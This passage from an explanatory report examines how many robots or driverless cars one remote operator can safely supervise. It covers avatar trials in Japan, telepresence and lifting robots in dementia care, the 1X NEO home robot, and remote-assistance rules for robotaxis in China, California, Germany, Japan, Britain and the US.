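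When both booths were occupied, the operator finished the first recommendation 194 times and started the second in 148 of those cases, or 76%. She missed the others because of technical trouble, such as an unstable network, or because she couldn't start in time. The busiest hour had 17 conversations. At an average of 81 seconds each, including the robots' briefing, they would have taken only 23 minutes, so an operator can be idle for most of an hour and still be unavailable when someone needs her.

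Conversations lasted 359 seconds on average and needed the operator for 81 of those seconds, so one operator could serve at most 359 ÷ 81, or about 4.4, booths. If four booths were always occupied and calls to the operator came at random times, the wait for each call would be about 75 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for two booths. Sakai and colleagues suggest using the Erlang C formula to find the upper limit, but they tested only two booths and did not measure how tired the operators became.

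### Japan's goal of ten avatars per person

The aquarium trial received money from Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme that calls remotely operated robots and on-screen characters "avatars". According to the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1*, one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars on a single task by 2030, as quickly and accurately as they could operate one. The aim is looser in *Reliability-ensuring Cybernetic Avatar Infrastructure Allowing Interactive Teleoperation*, a project summary from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). There, "multiple teleoperators" are to run more than ten avatars simultaneously, which could be achieved with almost as many operators as avatars.

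Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, calculate that one operator could serve five people if software handled 80% of each conversation. Like the basic fan-out formula, this assumes requests never overlap. If each person needed the operator 20% of the time, at random, two or more would need her at once about 26% of the time.

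Their own test, with 18 students, assigned three conversations to each operator. Half the students talked to avatars with no human help. The software handed a conversation to the operator if the student fell silent for ten seconds, if its replies seemed inappropriate, or if the student seemed bored. Students with an operator gave higher ratings for understanding and satisfaction. The software correctly classified its replies only 68% of the time and the students' engagement 70% of the time.

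People are not necessarily better than an automated system at deciding when to step in. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) first let operators interrupt whenever they thought a conversation was failing. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suspect that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when they should.

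They then added on-screen prompts for the operator, which appeared after signs such as a silence of more than four seconds or a run of very short answers. In a test with 60 students, students whose operator received prompts rated the avatar higher for empathy and interest than students who had only the software. Each operator handled one conversation at a time. The prompts would need adjusting for a person with dementia, who may take much longer than four seconds to find a word.

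An operator who steps in also has to know what has already happened. Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*, had a language model summarise conversations for the operator. Summaries a fifth as long as the original conveyed about half of its content, and summaries two-fifths as long conveyed about 70%. Catching up from a summary written as a short dialogue took at most half the mental effort of reading the whole conversation. In a care home, a summary could leave out a resident's remark that she hasn't drunk anything since breakfast, so the software should show facts like that separately.

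Moonshot researchers have also tried remotely operated robots with young children. In JST's *Three Demonstration Experiments on "Working with Teleoperated Interactive Robots"*, an older person greeted children through a robot as they arrived at nursery school, and an outside instructor read them picture books. The children accepted the robot, but its sensors could not pick up enough of the expressions and gestures that small children use instead of words. JST considers the evidence insufficient for a rigorous conclusion because the researchers did not compare the robots with staff working in person.

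Longer trials have followed, including a 184-day trial at Expo 2025 in Osaka, according to ATR's *The “Avatar Symbiotic Society” project, Social Field Experiment at the EXPO 2025* (2025). But the experiments by Glas, Sakai and Kawahara and their colleagues involved at most four robots per operator, well short of ten.

### Relatives at the controls

A telepresence robot is usually a screen and camera on a wheeled stand that someone drives remotely while talking through it. In care homes, that person is often a relative. *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents* (Hung, Wong and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 residents of Canadian care homes and 17 of their relatives and friends over two months, with no dropouts. The residents included people at various stages of dementia, and two-thirds were over 80.

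The relatives' average score on a 48-point scale of caregiver burden fell from 21.5 to 16.5 in the first month and to 15.8 by the end of the second. Residents reported less loneliness and a better quality of life. The results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, so some families may have felt better because they had got used to the care home or because researchers were taking an interest in them. The researchers' defence of their small sample was also circular, because it relied on a calculation that used the effects they had just found.

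Earlier research is more limited. In *Connecting the person with dementia and family*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2014) tested the Giraff telepresence robot with five people with dementia, who each had at least six conversations with a relative over six weeks. In *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic*, Hu, Wong and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 relatives and other care partners. *Facilitators and barriers to using telepresence robots in aged care settings*, a review of such studies, found that many residents liked seeing the caller, but some preferred an ordinary phone call.

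Telepresence robots can save staff time because the resident doesn't have to find a tablet or press a button to answer. Hung and colleagues point out that staff need not be present during calls, but they measured burden, loneliness and quality of life, not staff hours. If staff spend ten minutes helping with each tablet call and 18 residents each have three calls a week, robots could save nine hours a week. But charging, cleaning or moving 20 robots, the number in the wider Canadian project, would take almost 12 hours a week at five minutes per robot per day. A care home could easily lose staff time overall, even though the calls needed no help.

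These trials offer little evidence on operator ratios, because each relative drives one robot to visit one person. The arrangement works well for companionship because it gives each resident someone's full attention without using a paid operator's time. It doesn't provide cover at night, when the relative is asleep.

A paid operator might manage several telepresence robots if the robots drove themselves to residents' rooms and needed a person only on arrival. The robots would have to avoid people without help. At half a metre per second, a robot travels 15 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is manageable with care. If it keeps moving while it waits ten seconds for an operator, it travels five metres, which could be the length of a bedroom.

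Consent is also harder to get when a robot can move. A resident who can't work a phone benefits from calls that connect automatically, but she may be half dressed when the robot's camera turns towards her. The Canadian robots have a button for ending a call, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't understand what it is for. The robot could stay outside the door until the caller has spoken and the resident has had time to answer.

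### Touching and lifting people

Contact is gentlest when the resident starts it. *Can We Talk through a Robot As if Face-to-Face?* describes long-term fieldwork in a group home for people with dementia with Telenoid, a soft vinyl robot that copies a distant operator's voice and movements. Residents could hug it while they talked. A resident who becomes uncomfortable can usually let go of a small robot, but can't as easily get away from one that is lifting them out of bed.

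Delay is dangerous in physical care because force builds up while the operator waits to see what has happened. If a robot's arm touches a resident's ribs while moving at 20 centimetres per second, and the link has a 300-millisecond delay, the arm moves another six centimetres before a stop command can take effect, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the robot's padding and the resident's body have a combined stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force reaches 120 newtons, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. At two centimetres per second, the force would be only 12 newtons.

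Slow movement doesn't protect a person who starts to fall. Someone whose legs give way completely could drop up to 44 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A remote operator can't react quickly enough, so the robot itself has to sense the fall and support the person. The operator can choose when to begin a lift, check that a foot isn't caught, and decide whether the person is too distressed to continue.

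Experiments with objects give some idea of how an operator could divide attention among several robot arms. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects through clutter. Twenty tasks, each with a five-minute limit, would take at most 25 minutes of the operator's time, compared with 100 minutes if done one at a time. However, the robots succeeded less often, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the operator's input.

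A more recent study of object-handling robots, *Reverse to Advance* (2026), measured how much help one robot needed and estimated that ten would occupy an operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers did not run ten robots together, and they note that these averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at once. They propose pausing any robot that is waiting for help. That is safe for a robot holding a test tube, but a person hanging in a robot's arms may slip, panic or struggle to breathe.

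If a robot cannot pause safely during a lift, its neglect time is zero, and the fan-out formula gives one robot per operator. The operator could still look after several robots over a shift if only one was lifting at a time and the others could wait safely. The schedule would be tight, because most residents want to get up at about the same time in the morning.

In the multi-robot experiments above, one operator handled conversations or objects. None involved several robots lifting people, so they can't justify a ratio of robots to operators for physical care. A trial would first need to establish that one operator and one robot can lift people safely, then add a second robot and count slips, bruises, unfinished lifts and the minutes residents waited. It should also count the staff who stood nearby in case something went wrong. If every lift needs a carer in the room, employing a remote operator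 may add to staff costs without reducing the number of carers needed.

### NEO and its remote operators

The best-known home robot with human operators is NEO, a soft-covered humanoid about as tall as an adult, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries due in late 2026. Operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully by itself. In October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

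Accounts differ on whether customers have received their NEO robots yet. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described NEO as available for pre-order, but Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, updated later that month, says it ships to American homes. Either way, NEO has no long record of use with frail people.

When 1X launched its NEO robot in October 2025, it said that owners would book sessions with its operators for chores the robot could not do, and that operators could not take control without the owner's approval. Owners could also blur people in the video and mark rooms as off limits. These protections are sensible for an owner who wants help with the laundry, but a visiting grandchild or a paid carer hasn't agreed to anything, and an owner with dementia may not remember agreeing.

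1X has not published how many homes each operator of its NEO robot covers. If each home used an hour of headset control a day, 1,000 homes would need 125 eight-hour shifts every day. At $20 an hour, operator wages would cost $600 a month per home, more than the subscription price. The company therefore has to ration sessions or automate the chores quickly. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands can now sense touch and control their grip, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

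Buyers can't easily judge from advertising how much the robots do by themselves. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from six robot makers. The makers stated that the robot was acting autonomously in three videos, partly labelled one, and did not specify in five. Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. A family choosing a robot for a parent with dementia needs to know how much it relies on an operator, since a robot that needs one for every task may be useless when no operator is free.

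### A fall at three in the morning

Suppose an 84-year-old woman who lives alone falls on her way to the bathroom at 3 a.m. She weighs 60 kilograms, her hip hurts and she can't get up. A robot like NEO is charging in the next room. In a hospital, staff watching by camera could send a nurse, but the nearest person with a key to her home is 20 minutes away.

Somebody or something must first notice the fall. The woman may call out, or the robot's microphones may pick up the noise. An operator must then be able to connect without the woman having to book or approve a session. She could agree in advance that an operator may connect after an alarm, and name a relative to receive a record of every connection. The operator should speak before the robot moves, because a humanoid walking out of the dark could frighten her into trying to stand.

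Once connected, the operator can ask where it hurts, tell her to stay still, and call an ambulance. The robot may be most useful for light tasks, such as bringing a blanket and a phone, switching on the lights, and opening the front door for the ambulance crew.

The operator should not try to use the robot to lift her. According to Mchunu, 1X says that NEO can lift up to 70 kilograms but carry only 25, with 8 kilograms per arm. Being able to lift a load is little evidence that it can lift an injured person, who may twist or grab hold. The robot weighs about 30 kilograms. If it held the woman with her weight centred 30 centimetres in front of its ankles, their combined centre of gravity would be about 20 centimetres in front, probably beyond its toes. Unless it could brace itself or lean back far enough, it would fall on top of her. Lifting could also make a broken hip worse.

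One operator could cover many homes if the job were only to talk, fetch light objects and call for help. For example, an operator might cover 100 homes, each with one night-time fall a year that takes 40 minutes to handle and one false alarm a week that takes three minutes. Over a year of eight-hour nights, the falls would take 67 hours and the false alarms 260. The operator would be busy about 11% of the time, so roughly 11 of the 100 people who fell would have to wait. Most of them would fall while the operator was handling a false alarm, which the operator could leave at once.

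A second fall would be harder to handle if it happened while the operator was still dealing with the first. After calling the ambulance for the first woman, the operator could let software talk with her while they helped the second person. If she stopped replying for ten seconds, the software could alert the operator, much as Kawahara's system does, and should not wait for a scheduled check a minute later.

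Hiring more operators would shorten these waits, but the service also needs people who live near its customers, have keys, and know how to lift someone off the floor safely. If no such person is on call and the ambulance is an hour away, the woman will spend that hour on the floor, even if an operator answers within seconds.

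## What do the rules require?

Most rules on remote supervision apply to road vehicles. China has set a minimum number of remote operators for driverless taxis. California gives companies 30 seconds to answer emergency workers and requires remote staff to hold a driving licence, but lets each company decide how many staff it needs. German, Japanese and British laws mainly cover who is responsible for a driverless vehicle. When Senator Markey asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance in March 2026, the United States had no federal standard for it.

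### One operator for every three taxis

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines on automated transport in late 2023. They allowed companies to supervise fully driverless taxis remotely if the city government agreed, with at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Regulators have since loosened that ratio, according to Human Progress. The guidelines also require city buses to have a driver or safety operator on board. The draft Chinese safety standard from June 2026 would require the car to handle failures of remote assistance.

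A fixed ratio mainly protects against a surge. If every car in a fleet requests help at once, the last one gets its answer after roughly:

vehicles per operator × time per request

At 30 seconds per request, an operator needs a minute and a half to handle one request from each of three vehicles, but more than 21 minutes with Waymo's 43 vehicles per operator. An inspector can also check a ratio by counting people and cars, without data that companies prefer to keep secret.

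However, a ratio does not account for how often cars request help, how long each request takes, or whether the operator can see the passengers. It also does not help if the cars lose their connection, as they apparently did in Wuhan. As a company's software improves, the ratio still requires it to pay operators who have little to do, and underused operators may become less attentive.

A performance standard would regulate response time instead of the number of staff. For example, a company might have to answer 99% of each year's requests within ten seconds. Better software would then let it employ fewer people. But suppose its cars send 10,000 requests a day, and one blackout leaves 5,000 requests waiting for ten minutes. If the company answered the rest on time, it would still score 99.9% for the year. A regulator should therefore also require a drill in which, say, a third of the fleet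 requests help within the same minute.

California has not adopted a ratio or a standard of this kind. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to explain how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents must be available. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirement to services that have finished testing. The department, which issues permits for driverless cars, can at least compare a company's staffing with the method the company described.

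Washington, DC may also adopt a fixed ratio. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill that councilmember Charles Allen presented in November. It would let the city's taxi regulator set a ratio, limit remote operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles. With that many vehicles, a company would need 67 operators on duty under China's ratio, which would take about 280 employees to staff around the clock. Under Waymo's ratio, it would need five on duty and about 20 employees. The bill would also give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, so concern for jobs could influence the ratio, as it did in China.

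### Thirty seconds to reach a person

California passed AB 1777 in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and its main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. The law, reproduced on FindLaw, requires companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. A firefighter beside a car must also be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the firefighter move it, or move it as directed.

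The law requires whoever answers the phone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but nobody can keep track of thousands of cars at once. The California DMV's wording is more workable because it requires awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle", presumably the one the call is about.

A company may not need many people to meet the deadline. San Francisco's 31 calls to Waymo's hotline during the December 2025 blackout kept about half a telephone line busy on average, including time on hold. If such calls arrived at random, two people could answer about 91% of them within 30 seconds, and three could answer about 99%. Calls tend to cluster in an emergency, so a company would want a few more people. It must also keep these staff from having to answer routine requests from cars.

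Even when a remote operator answers quickly, the car may still block the road. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, told the city's March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves, KQED reported. AB 1777 requires operators to be able to move a car but sets no deadline for doing so. A limit on how long a car may block a lane after the call would be harder to meet than a limit on answering time, but would help an ambulance crew much more.

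Emergency officials can also order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and a company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. At the March hearing, San Francisco's fire and emergency departments had asked Waymo to connect its software to their warnings, but the company's representative would not commit. In the December blackout, some traffic lights failed hours before requests from Waymo's cars surged, so an early order could have moved many cars out of the dark streets before the surge.

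Companies certify their own compliance with AB 1777. The department may not renew a permit or approve a larger operating area without that certification, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. But the law does not require them to publish how quickly they answer calls. Cities could measure this themselves, since their dispatchers make many of those calls.

### Latency in the safety case

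Under California's requirements for remote assistants, a company must include its average and maximum latency in its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough. The requirements don't limit latency, but the company must describe how it tested that its service still works with those delays. It must also give the response times for remote assistance.

This should give the department better information than Markey received, since most companies did not tell him their worst-case latency. It also lets a company justify a longer delay for advice to a stationary car than for remote driving in traffic. But two companies could persuade the department to accept very different delays for the same job.

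### Licences, location and hours

California requires more of remote drivers than of remote assistants. A remote driver must have held a licence for the previous three years and have a nearly clean record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. An assistant needs only a valid licence, but both need training and certification for each type of task they handle.

Waymo has an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph. If the department classed its use as remote driving, the agents who used it would have to meet the stricter requirements.

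The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, reports that the department accepts foreign licences from remote agents. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore keep advising cars in California. But the few Motional agents who can't get a US licence because of a disability would not qualify unless they held a foreign one.

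The rules on working hours are also uneven. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day. According to the Assembly's briefing, remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no equivalent limit, so someone steering a robotaxi from an office could legally work longer than a taxi driver. The requirements for remote assistants don't cover working hours.

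Every remote assistant in California must also be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there. This goes beyond advice, and Shi and colleagues cite researchers who put such commands in a separate category, remote intervention. Holding the car still could have helped the pedestrian whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged in San Francisco. But on a fast road, the same command could leave passengers in the way of traffic, so assistants need to practise deciding when not to use it.

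### Who is responsible when nobody is driving?

Germany has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. When a vehicle cannot continue by itself, the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre it proposes and can approve it. The supervisor can also switch off the automated driving, and must contact the occupants promptly when a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. German law doesn't require constant watching or set a ratio of supervisors to vehicles. A 2022 ordinance also required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification, which may help them diagnose a fault but does little to prepare them to calm a passenger with dementia.

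A separate German ordinance on remote driving took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. It treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver, which in effect limits each operator to one moving vehicle at a time.

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company must appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely or ride in the vehicle. If a crash injures someone, a remote supervisor must notify the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, and send a staff member to the scene. This is valuable because an injured passenger may need more than spoken help. But the requirement applies to crashes, so it does not clearly cover a passenger who has a stroke while the car is running normally.

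Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company licensed as an operator to detect and respond to problems during journeys when nobody in the vehicle has to take charge. A passenger's sudden illness could reasonably count as one of these problems. Much depends on the detailed regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving, which a working party agreed in early 2026, relies mainly on safety cases and audits of how manufacturers manage safety. It does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. International terminology is also unsettled. Shi and colleagues note that a paper discussed at a UN road-traffic forum in 2024 uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance. Other researchers use the phrase for non-driving work such as talking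 to passengers. A staffing rule for "remote management" could therefore cover rider support in one country but not in another.

### What companies must report

California used to require companies that were testing vehicles to report each time a person or a fault switched off the automated driving. Its new rules replace those reports with figures on immobilised vehicles, hard braking, system failures and miles driven. None of these measures how often cars request help, a figure Markey could not get from the companies.

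The definition of an immobilised vehicle is also narrow. It covers a car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. In the December blackout, more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 would have counted. A car that held up an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove away by itself might not appear in these reports.

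The definition could also make companies that use remote driving look worse. A stuck car would count as an immobilisation if a Tesla operator took control to move it, but not if a Waymo agent freed it with advice, even if it had blocked the lane for the same time. Under California's older measure, the stoppage event, both cases would count the same.

Each report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether other cars from the company were stuck at the same time. The Assembly's list of required details doesn't include whether anyone was inside the car. Adding that detail would be easy and would show how often passengers get stranded.

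Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation has been able to issue a formal notice, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the officer considers the behaviour dangerous, the company must pass the notice to the department within 24 hours. The California State Assembly notes that the notice carries no specified penalty and that police don't have to send the department a copy. The department therefore depends on companies to pass on the notices they receive.

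### California's freeway ban

Until April 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, restrict where and when the cars operate, or require a person on board. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, but the order did not become public until the 17th.

The department blamed Waymo cars for repeatedly entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency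 vehicles and other hazards.

Neither the stated reasons nor these conditions mention remote assistance, so they do not show whether remote staff had any part in the incidents. If the cars drove into the closure without requesting help, more agents would have made no difference. If they requested help and received a wrong answer, better detection software would fix only part of the problem. The department can demand information about an incident, and before it reopens the freeways, it should ask whether the cars sent any requests.

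### Federal proposals

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles while the states license drivers. A remote assistant is neither part of the vehicle nor its driver, so the job fits poorly into that division.

On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistants. He accepted that these assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. The announcement included nothing about operator ratios or help for passengers.

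Two other bills concern driverless cars more broadly. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin proposed national standards in July to stop the cars from impeding emergency operations. The SELF DRIVE Act is meant to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, set federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority. Cannon's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that it had reached a House subcommittee by February. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

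### Passengers who cannot help themselves

AB 1777's 30-second deadline covers police officers, firefighters and dispatchers, but not passengers who call for help. Some rules include duties to passengers, but they leave large gaps for people who can't call or get out.

| Rule | Duty to passengers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's vehicle rules | Provide a two-way link for use when a failure or other danger arises | The passenger may be unable to speak |
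| Germany's technical supervision | Contact the occupants after a minimal risk stop | Illness may not cause the car to stop |
| Japan's Road Traffic Act | Call the fire service and send staff after a crash with injuries | Illness without a crash |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Publish the steps taken for older and disabled passengers, and to safeguard passengers generally | Publishing the steps does not ensure that they are adequate |

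The British requirement applies to companies with a permit for automated passenger services, and is the only one in the table that names older and disabled people. The requirement could be useful if companies had to publish results, such as how long stranded wheelchair users waited for someone to reach them. A description of training courses and app features would reveal much less.

California also requires each company to give emergency workers a plan for handling its cars. The plan must explain how to tell whether passengers are inside, how to help them out, and where rescuers can safely cut into the vehicle. These instructions can help an unconscious passenger only after somebody has called for help. Companies must continuously monitor the vehicle and its communication link, but this does not necessarily include checking on the passenger. California's separate rule on minors covers who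 may charter a car but does not set how quickly someone must help a child who is already in one.

A better rule would cover the whole time from the first sign of trouble until somebody reaches the passenger. A company could test its response by having staff pretend to be unconscious at unannounced times and places. The regulator could then set separate time limits for noticing the problem, speaking to the passenger, calling an ambulance and opening the door.

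None of these road rules cover care robots, so a company could assign an operator ten homes or 1,000 without breaking them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, which include much medical software, but it does not limit how many systems one person may oversee. Utah's pilots regulate the share of AI consultations that doctors review but not how many each doctor may review in a day, so a company could meet a 10% target by overworking one doctor.

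Conventional hospital care has stricter staffing rules. California requires at least one nurse for every four patients on a telemetry ward. But that ratio applies to the nurses on the ward, and it doesn't limit how many heart traces a technician in another building may watch.
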